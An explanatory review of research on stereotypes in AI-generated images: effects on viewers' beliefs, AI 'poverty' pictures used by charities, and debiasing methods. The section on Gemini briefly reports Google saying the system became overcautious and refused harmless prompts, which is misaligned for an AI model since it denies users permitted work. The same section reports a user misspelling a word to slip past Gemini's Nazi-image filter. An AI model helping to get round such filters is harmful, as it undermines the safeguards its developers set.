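Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, used more pictures and a less direct measure. Across three studies, they told most of their 1,881 American participants that they were evaluating a new image generator. These participants picked prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each. The list included six occupations associated with men, such as physicist, and six associated with women, such as nurse, except in a comparison group that saw only objects. Participants counted how many of the four pictures looked like real photographs, a task that drew no attention to gender.

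The researchers made all the pictures beforehand with Stable Diffusion XL, which let them control the mix of men and women. The most stereotyped set was close to what the generator normally produces. Women made up 2% of the software developers it generated, compared with 20.3% of those working in the United States.

Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words using two keys. In one round, one key is for words such as "he" and "genius", and the other is for words such as "she" and "friendly". Another round pairs "he" with "friendly" and "she" with "genius". Someone who links brilliance with men should be faster in the first round than in the second, which gives a positive score. A score of zero means no difference in speed.

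| Pictures seen | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only, such as books or a bird | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | Not tested | 0.18 | Not tested |
| All four people fit the stereotype | 0.18 | Not tested | Not tested |
| At least three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two men and two women | 0.22 | Not tested | 0.17 |
| All four people contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

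People who saw stereotyped pictures did not score higher than people who saw only objects. Their scores were slightly lower, though not significantly. Sim and colleagues suggest that people already hold this association strongly, so briefly seeing pictures that match it adds little. The results don't rule out a small effect. For the set in which every person fitted the stereotype, they are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.16 standard deviations.

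Counter-stereotypic pictures halved the score in Study 1. In Study 2, people who saw these pictures scored lower than people who saw no pictures, but only just significantly (p = 0.049), and they did not score significantly lower than people who saw objects. In Study 3, the effect disappeared. The researchers ran this study in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration, and note that participants may have been worn out by news about diversity programmes and AI.

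A simpler explanation is that the true effect is small and Study 1's estimate was too high. Pooling the three comparisons with people who saw objects gives a reduction of about 0.04, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is borderline statistically significant. The paper's findings about who is most affected also differed between the studies. The counter-stereotypic pictures seemed to work best on frequent users of image generators in Study 1 and on older people in Study 2, but neither pattern appeared in the other study.

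The researchers also asked participants directly whether they thought men were more likely than women to be geniuses. In Study 1, the pictures had no significant effect on the answers, even where they changed reaction times.

Study 3 also asked participants what an image generator should show. The most popular answer, at 44%, was the real proportions of men and women in each job, and another 32% wanted equal numbers. Only 4% preferred the counter-stereotypic option, perhaps partly because of its wording. It described showing more women than men, whereas the pictures in the experiment had also shown men as nurses and receptionists.

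### Searching for pictures and remembering them

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied pictures found through Google rather than generated ones, but generators learn from pictures on the web. The researchers first collected the top 100 image results for each of 3,495 kinds of people, from bankers to neighbours, and measured the balance of men and women on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the occupations they could match to US employment figures, the pictures skewed more male, averaging 0.15 compared with 0.08 for the real workforce.

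For the experiment, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 423 finished. Participants in one group each searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each one. Those in a second group did the same with Google News but uploaded written descriptions. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, and the researchers measured the strength of these associations regardless of direction, so a rating of −0.6 for a nurse counted as much as 0.6 for a plumber.

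People who searched for images showed stronger gender associations than people who searched for text. One likely reason is that a sentence about a doctor can leave out the doctor's gender, while a photograph nearly always suggests one.

Participants rated each job right after uploading a picture, so some may have been partly describing the picture they had just chosen. Their choices may also have reflected beliefs they already held. Someone who thinks of plumbers as men, for example, could pick a male plumber from the results and then rate the job as male. Random assignment still shows that searching for images had a different effect from searching for text, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the results Google supplied from the effect of participants' choices among them.

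Science News Explores reports that when the researchers tested people again three days later, the group who had seen stereotyped images still had stronger biases, unlike the groups who had read text or seen unrelated material. The article describes this as a change from what the same people had thought before, but the experiment compared randomly assigned groups. Even so, three days is long enough to rule out the simplest kind of anchoring, and this result is the best sign in any of these studies that the effect of pictures can last. However, the experiment was about gender, and participants spent time searching for each picture, which is more effort than most people give to an illustration in an article.

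Another study of search results, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), suggests that pictures can affect decisions. It examined the gender of people in image searches across 37 countries and tested how such results affect viewers. In Sim and colleagues' summary, people who saw stereotyped pictures of occupations favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped ones. Sim and colleagues add that the stereotyped pictures did not change participants' thinking by themselves. The gap may therefore have come mainly from the less stereotyped pictures weakening a preference people already had.

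### Choosing a financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of people in a single job, financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men.

The 100 participants looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 rounds, one group saw the generated images of managers, three at a time for a second and a half, while the other group saw fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Both groups then did another 100 rounds.

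| Person chosen | Before generated managers | After | Before fractals | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

People who saw the generated pictures chose White men 5.8 percentage points more often afterwards, while those who saw fractals chose them 1.1 points less often. The difference is about 7 points, but could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13. Choices also shifted for no obvious reason, as when the fractal group chose Black women 2.5 points more often afterwards. But Glickman and Sharot found the main effect again in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task, so it is probably not due to chance.

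Whether the participants became less accurate depends on who is most likely to hold the job. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men. If the racial mix is similar among men and women, White women are the largest group. A White woman would then usually have been the best answer, and participants who switched to White men would have become less accurate. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the question has no definitive right answer, but they estimate that White men are not the group most likely to hold the job.

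Glickman and Sharot told participants that the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, but the pictures still changed their choices. This agrees with AlDahoul and colleagues' finding that an AI label gives no protection. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, however, the label did matter. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a program that chose "sad" too often. Over 300 rounds, people who knew they were working with a program came to answer "sad" 61% of the time, compared with 55% for those who thought the same answers came from another person.

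The two label results don't really conflict. In the face task, the program gave advice on a question with a correct answer, and people may have trusted a machine more than a stranger. A picture of a bearded man offers no advice, and labeling it as AI-made doesn't help viewers learn how unusual beards are among the men it is supposed to represent.

### Why the results differ

Pictures had clearer effects when researchers asked about what the pictures had shown. AlDahoul and colleagues showed pictures of beards and asked about beards, and Glickman and Sharot showed pictures of financial managers and asked who looked like one. Sim and colleagues showed pictures of physicists and nurses but tested whether people link men with brilliance, a link no picture shows. The stereotyped pictures had no measurable effect on that link. Viewers can learn that a generator draws male physicists, or even conclude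 that most physicists are men, without changing their view of who is clever.

Attention may also matter. Participants who had to describe each man's facial hair almost certainly noticed the beards, whereas Sim and colleagues' participants were checking whether pictures looked like photographs. Sim and colleagues' stereotyped sets also contained as many women as men overall, because half the occupations were associated with women, so viewers could pick up the stereotype only by noticing which people were shown in which jobs.

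A study that compares stereotyped pictures with varied ones will find a difference if either kind has an effect. To tell which kind is responsible, researchers need a control group that sees no relevant pictures. Sim and colleagues had such a group and found signs of an effect only from the counter-stereotypic pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues also had one and found effects in both directions. So pictures can strengthen a stereotype that people already know, at least in estimates they give immediately.

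These results suggest that someone who has just seen six Mexicans in sombreros would probably overestimate how many Mexicans wear them. None of the experiments shows that this person would also come to think of Mexicans as rural or backward, or treat a Mexican job applicant differently. Pictures of an unfamiliar country could still have more influence than pictures of accountants, because participants judged only Middle Easterners as a single group or people in jobs that exist in every country, not the people of one foreign country.

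### Months of pictures

Most people see generated pictures a few at a time, among everything else on their screens, over many years. Each experiment lasted only a single session. In the face task, participants' answers drifted further with each block of rounds, so repetition can build an effect within an hour or so. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long such effects last, but argue that even temporary ones could matter because so many people use these systems.

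How much small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose seeing a stereotyped picture each day raises someone's estimate by one percentage point. If half the effect fades every day, the total never exceeds 2 points. If half fades every month, the total would approach 44 points, although later pictures would presumably have less effect. A study that measures people only once, right after they see the pictures, would give the same result in both cases.

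*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) draws on cultivation theory, the idea that media gradually shape how people see the world, to argue that if inclusive content reduces bias in the short term, constant exposure could reduce it in the long term. This is plausible, and the same reasoning would apply to stereotyped content, but the experiments it describes support only the short-term claim.

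Sim and colleagues repeated the reaction-time test with some participants about ten weeks later, without showing them more pictures. They report the results only in an appendix and draw no conclusion from them about lasting effects.

They also found that people who use image generators more often agree more with sexist statements and with the idea that men are more brilliant than women. The correlations in Study 2 were weak, between 0.13 and 0.21. Years of seeing stereotyped pictures could have produced this pattern, but so could a difference between men and women. Men agreed with such statements more than women did in Study 1, so if men also use generators more, the pattern could appear even if the pictures hadn't changed anyone's beliefs.

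## How stereotyped pictures are chosen and published

A generated picture reaches the public only after somebody decides to publish it. A designer who needs a picture of a Mexican person for a travel article might prompt for "a Mexican person", get four people in sombreros and pick the one with the best light. This is uncritical use, because the designer accepts the default image and publishes it without noticing that it follows a pattern. People who do notice a stereotype may still publish it. BuzzFeed, for example, published its Barbie pictures while warning readers about the stereotypes in them.

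Image generators can spare publishers photo libraries' licence fees, which can burden small and medium-sized news organisations, according to *Pixels of Prejudice*, a paper on AI pictures in journalism. Generated pictures are especially useful for lifestyle features and for abstract subjects such as economics, which have no obvious photograph. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (van Kolfschooten and Pilottin, 2024) says that generated pictures about health increasingly appear in newspapers, advertisements, teaching materials and academic journals.

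### Why the pattern is easy to miss

One picture of a male doctor is unremarkable, because many doctors are men. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from the German research institute bidt, explains that this kind of bias becomes visible only across many pictures. It describes an analysis of 192 generated pictures of "competent" people and 192 of "warm" people. Men were much more common than women among the "competent" people, and the ratio was nearly reversed among the "warm" ones. Someone who generated only one picture of each would probably get a man and a woman, and might think the results were balanced.

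Even four pictures are too few to show whether a generator draws men more often than women. One that drew both equally often would still produce four men one time in 16. If a hundred charities each publish one generated picture of the same dusty African village, each charity has seen only its own picture and can't tell that the others match it.

A sombrero is easier to recognize as a stereotype, because a single one can make a user who knows Mexico suspicious. Users unfamiliar with the country may take the hat as a sign that the generator followed the prompt.

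*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this from interviews with 17 people recruited through Reddit. Participants first described or sketched what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person". They then looked at pictures from three generators, and the researchers didn't reveal until the end that AI had made them. Later, they chose between pictures from ordinary prompts and pictures from prompts that a language model had rewritten to reduce stereotypes.

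Participants valued inclusive pictures but often found the stereotyped ones more recognisable and closer to what they expected. The less stereotyped pictures were often generic and fitted the prompt less closely, so participants who preferred a stereotyped picture may have been choosing the one that matched the prompt better. The procedure may also have favoured the stereotyped pictures, since someone who has just sketched a Parisian in a beret will probably be disappointed by a picture of one without it.

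### Choosing from what is on offer

In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied how users choose pictures. They collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva in 2024, and found that these tools replicated and amplified sex and racial stereotypes by offering users more stereotyped pictures to choose from.

In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, participants were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the available pictures were stereotyped. Their existing biases also affected their choices. When the researchers reduced the number of stereotyped pictures, participants made fewer biased choices.

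A simple model, which is not taken from the study, shows how supply and bias can combine. Suppose a user sees s stereotyped pictures and n others, and finds each stereotyped picture w times as appealing as each of the others. Then:

chance of choosing a stereotyped picture = (s × w) / (s × w + n)

| Stereotyped pictures out of four | User with no preference (w = 1) | User who prefers the stereotype (w = 2) |
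|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

If three of the four pictures are stereotyped, removing the second user's preference for stereotyped pictures lowers the chance that they choose one only from 86% to 75%. Replacing two of the three stereotyped pictures lowers it to 40%, even if the preference remains. When all four pictures are stereotyped, the user's preferences make no difference. Midjourney put sombreros or similar hats on people in 99 of Rest of World's 100 images of Mexicans. At that rate, a user who makes four pictures gets such a hat in all four about 96% of the time.

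Real users can reject all four pictures and write a better prompt, an option the model does not include. But they will do this only if they see something wrong with the first set.

### When awareness helps

Gao and colleagues also tested whether people choose differently once they are aware of stereotypes in AI content. Awareness could lead participants to correct themselves when a stereotype seemed harmful, but it did not make them choose stereotypes that seemed harmless less often.

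The second result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The experiments averaged about 600 people each. An experiment of that size with two equal groups would probably miss any effect smaller than about 8 percentage points.

The experiments concerned sex and race, so applying their results to nationality takes some guesswork. A foreign designer would probably consider a sombrero, a Swiss chalet or a bright sari harmless. But Indian focus groups objected to festive pictures like these, which made their country look exotic. If awareness helps only when the person choosing a picture already sees harm in it, it will do little about stereotypes that mainly offend the people they depict.

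### Whether an AI label makes people suspicious

In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested whether people look harder for bias when they know that a picture came from a generator. Earlier in the study, they had found that generated portraits of people in science and engineering jobs were almost exclusively of white men, many of them older. For the experiment, which had 495 participants, they told some that AI had made the pictures they saw and others that humans had.

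Participants thought pictures of college students were less biased if they believed that AI had made them. The AI label did not make pictures of older people seem less biased, and participants reported more moral outrage at those pictures than when they thought humans were responsible.

So the label can make people less wary or more wary. The experiment tested only two kinds of subject, so it can't show why the effect differs. The reason could be the age of the people shown, or how unfair viewers already consider the usual portrayal of that group. bidt describes preliminary findings from another project in which people regarded AI as fairer than human creators, perhaps because they associate it with data rather than prejudice. But participants also thought it sensible to check AI content more carefully.

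These results are compatible with AlDahoul and colleagues' finding that a label didn't change participants' estimates, because a viewer can call a picture biased and still be influenced by it, or call it unbiased and learn nothing from it. The participants also weren't deciding what to publish, and an editor may be more careful than someone answering a survey.

### Poverty for sale

Stock photo sites sell pictures to publishers, and many now sell generated ones. The buyer doesn't have to write a prompt, because someone else has already written one, accepted the result and uploaded it.

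In October 2025, The Guardian reported on AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty on stock image sites and in aid campaigns. According to PetaPixel's summary of the story, *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*, searches for "poverty" on Adobe Stock and Freepik turned up scores of them. In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025) describes images of "Asian children" swimming in rivers of waste, skeletal infants, and white volunteers in baseball caps embracing grateful African children. One caption described a young mother amid "the chaos of war in Africa", but the background was an undamaged café.

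Benest, deputy director of the International Broadcasting Trust, a British media charity, adds that the sites clearly mark these pictures as AI-made. But according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), the news site Crikey found that people had bought generated pictures of the war in Israel and Gaza from Adobe Stock and used them online without any label.

Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told The Guardian that customers drive the demand, and compared the site's efforts to "trying to dry the ocean." Adobe did not comment on the story. The photographer Robert Kneschke calculated that people uploaded 300 million AI pictures to Adobe Stock in three years, as many as photographers had uploaded in 20 years. Adobe has disputed his figures.

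Abela has a point, because Gao and colleagues found that people's existing biases affect what they choose. But they also found that what people are offered affects their choices, and a stock site controls which pictures its search shows first. If Freepik mixed photographs of poor people at work or at school into the first page of results for "poverty", some buyers would probably choose them. It is hard to guess how many, since the experiments tested ordinary adults rather than charities' picture editors.

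### African doctors and white children

Arsenii Alenichev, who led the study of Midjourney's captions for photographs of human zoos, has been researching these pictures since 2023. That year, in a comment in *The Lancet Global Health*, he and two co-authors described trying to reverse a familiar scene from aid campaigns, the white doctor treating African children. When they asked Midjourney for Black African doctors treating white children, it kept making the children Black.

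This is an extreme case of what Jha and colleagues call stereotypical pull. The researchers knew the cliché, rejected it and prompted for the opposite, but still got much of what they were trying to avoid. Newer generators follow prompts far more closely, so the same request may well succeed today.

By 2025, concern had shifted from what generators could draw to what organisations were publishing. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) warn of "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, another comment in the same journal. Poverty porn is an older term for pictures that sensationalise the suffering of poor people or present them as objects of pity. PetaPixel reports that Alenichev has collected hundreds of AI pictures used by aid agencies, and that he thinks these pictures copy the "visual grammar of poverty".

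The Guardian's story named the United Nations and the children's charity Plan International. The UN had published a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict, and took it down after the newspaper contacted it. A Plan International video that included AI imagery was still online when PetaPixel published its article.

*Artificial Authenticity*, a University of East Anglia report, analysed a larger set of 171 AI pictures from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, the World Health Organization and the conservation charity WWF. Nearly 70% were meant to look like photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 pictures, many of them showing children. The environment came next with 35, then human rights with 32.

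These figures show that large organisations publish such pictures, but not how many of the pictures are stereotyped. A charity that feeds hungry people has good reason to show hunger, so a picture of hunger is not necessarily a stereotype. The figures also do not show how common AI pictures are among everything that charities publish. Benest says it is unclear how much charities use AI stock pictures, but he is confident that more charities are making AI pictures themselves.

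### Consent, privacy and cost

The strongest argument for generated pictures is that they don't expose a real person. A girl who has survived sexual violence may suffer again if a charity photographs her for a campaign, and the photograph can stay in circulation for the rest of her life. Some public commenters in the University of East Anglia's study welcomed AI for this reason.

Cost is another reason charities use generated pictures, which need no photographer, travel or consent forms and carry no security risks. Benest points out that Britain and the United States have cut their aid budgets heavily. *Real stories deserve real images* (Barollier, 2026) compares paying for photography in some of the world's hardest places to work with paying $10 a month for a generator. Barollier, who is head of communications at Gavi, which funds vaccines in poorer countries, rejects the cheaper option.

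Critics reply that a picture of an invented victim can still misrepresent real people. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI*, a guide for charities, argues that privacy can't justify replacing people with stereotypes. It recommends hiring local photographers, reusing old photographs with fresh consent, or using maps and diagrams.

Much of this dispute is about two different harms. A generated picture protects the girl who would otherwise have been photographed, but not the other people in her town, who never consented to its being shown as a place of rubble and misery. A charity could protect the survivor equally well by generating a girl in a tidy school uniform, so privacy is a reason to use an invented person but not to use any particular stereotype.

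The charity Breast Cancer Now used AI carefully for its "Gallery of Hope", which shows women with incurable breast cancer in the futures they imagined having if they had more time. The women decided what the pictures should show. Benest praises the project but notes that it took considerable money and expertise, which removes much of the cost advantage of using AI.

### Old habits and new software

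Aid agencies published degrading pictures long before image generators existed. One researcher examined 320 photographs that 32 of the largest international charities operating in the United States used for fundraising in March 2017. According to *Many Global Charities Refrain From ‘Poverty Porn’ Imagery to Raise Money* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2021), the pictures often distorted everyday life in poorer countries, despite decades of pressure on charities to stop.

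Kate Kardol, a communications consultant who works with charities, blames stereotyped pictures on the sector's "visual habits" and its imbalances of power. In a statement in Fairpicture's guide, Kardol argues that AI will accelerate the clichés unless charities change how they commission pictures, seek consent and decide who tells the story. On this view, if generators were banned, charities would go back to photographers and give them the same instructions.

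The 2017 photographs are strong evidence that the habits came before the generators. Those habits also help explain the generators' stereotyped images, since generators learn from published pictures. But the attempt to reverse the scene with the African doctors shows that habits aren't the whole explanation. A photographer can photograph a Black doctor with a white patient on request, whatever pictures that photographer has seen before, but Midjourney in 2023 could not reliably produce such an image. An organisation with good intentions could therefore still end up with a stereotyped picture, especially if it used the default image.

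The low price of generated pictures probably adds to the problem. A publisher that once had to fly someone to Burkina Faso for a picture can now generate one, but loses the chance that the person will come back with something unexpected.

### What public comments can and can't show

The University of East Anglia researchers also read more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI and 122 criticised the pictures' technical or visual quality. Only 80 were about the cause itself. The organisations had properly captioned 85% of the pictures as AI-made but still drew criticism. When they had not disclosed that a picture was AI-made, commenters focused on working out whether it was real.

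The researchers conclude that AI pictures can damage trust in charities. This is plausible, but people who comment online are not typical of the people who see a campaign, and annoyed viewers may be more likely to comment. Comparing these comments with those on similar campaigns that used photographs would help test the conclusion, as would donation figures.

The comments also provide little evidence about stereotypes, because a viewer can complain that a picture of a starving child is fake and still believe afterward that most children in that country are starving. None of these campaign studies measured viewers' beliefs about a country before and after they saw the pictures. Gao and colleagues conclude that offering fewer stereotyped pictures can reduce biased beliefs as well as biased choices, but they studied sex and race.

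A charity could test fairly cheaply how such images affect beliefs. It could send half its supporters an appeal with a generator's default image of a Malawian village and the other half the same appeal with an ordinary photograph from that village. A month later, it could ask both groups how many Malawian children go to school or how many households have a mobile phone. The experiments on beliefs described earlier give reason to expect some immediate effect, but they are not enough to predict its size after a month.

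### New rules for charities

Some organisations now have rules for using AI imagery. In April 2026 Barollier explained that Gavi will never use AI to depict real people, communities or places. It still allows AI for abstract illustrations and animation that doesn't look real. Gavi's news platform relies on nearly 100 freelancers, many of whom report on their own communities.

Health Action International, a charity that campaigns for access to medicines, updated its image policy after the 2025 *Lancet Global Health* comment. The policy has a section on AI, but its central principle is that all pictures, whether made by people or AI, should be "equitable, accurate, and serve to counter stereotypes".

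Gavi's rule is easier to enforce because staff usually know whether they used a generator, though it would not by itself exclude clichéd photographs. Health Action International's principle also covers photographs, but somebody has to judge each picture, and a stereotype may be noticeable only when a year's published pictures are viewed together. An organisation could adopt both rules and do such a review every year.

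Britain's Fundraising Regulator has issued guidance on AI for charities. In October 2026, its policy director asked charities to consider whether their use of AI is legal, open, honest and respectful, as well as whether it saves time or money (Winyard, in *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*).

*Bots for good?*, a YouGov survey of 2,097 members of the British public, found that 69% opposed charities using AI to create fictional stories or images of the kinds of people they help, while 12% considered it acceptable, according to Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026). Opposition fell to 44% for AI-written stories based on real people's experiences and checked by a person, so respondents may have objected mainly to the fiction. YouGov didn't mention stereotypes in the question, and respondents might have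 objected just as much to a charity hiring actors to pose as refugees.

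## Attempts to make generated images more varied

Developers can make a generator produce a wider range of people and scenes, whereas a charity's image policy applies only after an image has been generated. Google tried to make Gemini's images more varied in early 2024, but Gemini showed diverse groups of people in historical settings that had not been diverse.

### Gemini's soldiers of 1943

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, a user on X asked for a German soldier from 1943, misspelling "soldier" to get past the filters that block pictures of Nazis. The results appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. Other users posted pictures of the Pope and America's Founding Fathers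 as people of colour. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". By 22 February, Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai called the offensive and biased responses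 "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing.

Google brought back pictures of people about six months later, with a newer model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying subscribers using Gemini in English would get them first. Gemini would still not draw minors or make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Google said it had made technical improvements and worked on its tests and "clear product principles", but it did not explain what now determines when Gemini varies the people it draws.

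### Details that the context settles

Raghavan's post doesn't describe the tuning, but a simple rule would produce the same mistake. Suppose a system adds a random ethnicity to every prompt that mentions people without specifying one. This works well for "a person walking a dog". "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify an ethnicity either, but the date and the army strongly imply one. The system would still add a random ethnicity, because it checks only whether the prompt states one and ignores what the whole prompt implies.

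Researchers' methods can have the same gap. *EquiSteer* (2026) aims to produce equal numbers of men and women for "a photo of a doctor" while leaving "a photo of a male doctor" unchanged. This rule protects users who state what they want, but it doesn't clearly cover a prompt for the Founding Fathers, who were white even if the prompt doesn't say so.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of 756 fact-checked cases to measure how far instructions to be diverse distort the race and gender of historical groups. It also proposes a remedy in which a language model first supplies facts about who belonged to the group, either from its training or from sources it retrieves, and the image generator receives them along with the request for diversity. Wan, Wu and colleagues report that this makes the pictures significantly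 more accurate and keeps the variety. The method depends on the facts the language model supplies, so it should work better for the Founding Fathers than for the crew of an obscure merchant ship.

Crude efforts to make images more varied had caused problems before Gemini. In late 2023, AlgorithmWatch gave the same four prompts to Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Kandinsky, a generator from the Russian company Sber AI. Adobe had promised to counter harmful bias, and Firefly seemed to rewrite prompts automatically to vary skin tone and gender. AlgorithmWatch found the rewriting heavy-handed and some of the results comical. It still ranked Midjourney worst, because Midjourney's images of presidential candidates showed only white American men.

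One prompt described a doctor from Ghana talking to a child in an Oslo hospital, and none of the three tools drew a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. When Firefly drew Chinese businesspeople eating Spanish food in Barcelona, it gave them chopsticks, so varying skin tone had not removed clichés about nationality. Firefly also adapted its images to the user's country, giving presidential candidates Spanish flags in Spain and German flags in Germany. But the scenes still looked like American rallies, and neither country's citizens elect a president. The comparison included only 16 pictures from each tool, too few to show how often such results occur.

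### More detailed prompts

Users can try to avoid a default image by describing a different one in the prompt. Early generators often ignored such descriptions. For example, Stable Diffusion drew a hut when asked for an African man's mansion. Newer generators follow prompts much better. Barve and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the descriptions.

In one experiment, DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core generated four pictures for each of 100 short prompts, 34 of which named a nationality. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a list of yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the clothes or props reinforced a negative stereotype of the nationality. The share of yes answers was the stereotype score. GPT-4o then expanded each prompt. "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi in a city, reflecting the country's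 diversity and modernity. The same generators made new pictures from the expanded prompts, and GPT-4o scored those too.

The average score fell by 61% for nationalities (from 0.36 to 0.14), 69% for occupations and 51% for adjectives such as "beautiful". Stereotypes about nationalities' clothing, lifestyle and props each fell by about two-thirds. Pictures of Bangladeshis, which had often shown markets and rural scenes, now showed city skylines, social events and offices.

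GPT-4o scored images made from prompts it had written, which could have made it lenient. The researchers checked 90 sets of images by hand and agreed with its nationality judgments about 88% of the time before the change and 87% after, so there is no obvious sign of leniency. But the 13% error rate is nearly as large as the final score of 0.14, so the 61% figure is rough.

The score also doesn't measure variety. A hundred images of confident Bangladeshis in suits in front of office towers would score well, though they would be just as uniform as a hundred images of Bangladeshis in a market. The expanded prompts may have only replaced one default image with a more flattering one. A language model's rewriting also added snow and pyramids to the prompts that Urman and colleagues audited, so the effect of rewriting depends heavily on the instructions the language model receives.

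The expanded prompts changed the settings of the images more than the people in them. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert, and every dietitian was still a woman. Many of the new images showed several people, perhaps to signal diversity, although the prompt described only one.

The 17 interviewees were almost evenly divided. Each compared the original and new pictures for nine prompts. Across these 153 comparisons, they preferred the new pictures in 47% and the originals in 43%, a difference of six choices. They were undecided in the rest.

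The participants' comments help explain the split. One wasn't sure what Bangladeshis look like and, thinking of Indian friends, expected dark skin and facial hair. This participant would have accepted a picture with a beard and the right clothes. Another expected a picture of a French person to include narrow streets, a small café and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Expectations could also change during the interview. One participant had accepted light-skinned Western women for "a beautiful person" but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

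All 17 participants lived in the United States, so their preferences are weak evidence of what people in Bangladesh would choose. Barve and colleagues conclude that some familiar details should stay. A sushi chef in traditional dress may look authentic, for example, and removing every such detail would produce bland pictures that oversimplify the culture.

### Retraining on photographs

Better prompts leave the generator's own associations in place. AlDahoul and colleagues tried to change those associations by retraining Stable Diffusion XL, which had drawn nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes. They worked in four steps:

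1. They downloaded a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces from the photo site Flickr, chosen because the people vary widely in age and race.
2. Nobody had labelled the photographs by race, so the researchers' own software assigned a race to each one.
3. They trained the generator on the labelled photographs with a technique called LoRA, which adjusts relatively few numbers and is therefore much cheaper than full training.
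4. They generated new pictures and again scored how similar the faces within each racial group were.

Faces became more varied in every group. The average similarity between Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and between Latin American faces from 0.54 to 0.39.

The similarity scores rely on the same software that labelled the training photographs, so they aren't an independent check. They also don't show how much variety is still missing. The score for real photographs of Middle Eastern people would be a useful comparison, because generated images shouldn't score much lower.

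AlDahoul and colleagues built another version to control how many people of each race and gender appear. They had the ordinary generator draw people in 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of race and gender, then trained a separate set of adjustments on each combination. For each request, the system picks one of the 12 sets at random, with odds the user can choose. With equal odds, "a photo of a person" produced almost equal numbers of people of each race and gender. The method also worked for words it had not been trained on, such as "intelligent" and "criminal".

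This version was trained on the ordinary generator's pictures, so the faces within each group were probably just as uniform. A user could get equal numbers of people from six races, and all the Middle Eastern men could still have beards. Choosing race at random would also repeat Gemini's mistake unless the system first checked the context.

### Adding the missing scenes

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues widened the range of scenes without retraining the generators. They chose the 20 values with the lowest breadth in three open generators and sorted each generator's pictures by setting, number of people, activity and social position. Pictures of success, for instance, mostly showed one formally dressed person in an office, so homes and groups were missing. To fill such gaps, they used a language model to write 20 scenes for each value, such as people of different ages celebrating at home.

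They added these scenes in two ways. The simpler method attaches the scene to the prompt, so that "a successful person" becomes "a successful person, a group of people of different ages celebrating at home". The other leaves the user's words alone and changes the numbers that the encoder makes from them:

steered prompt = original prompt + strength × (added scene − empty prompt)

Subtracting the empty prompt leaves only what the scene description contributes. The method adds that contribution to the filler positions after the user's prompt, so the numbers for the user's words stay the same. It applies the change only in the early noise-removal steps, then returns to the original prompt for the fine detail.

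For each value, the researchers combined two pictures of each added scene with ten ordinary pictures, making 50 in all. They also used a program to rate how attractive the pictures looked.

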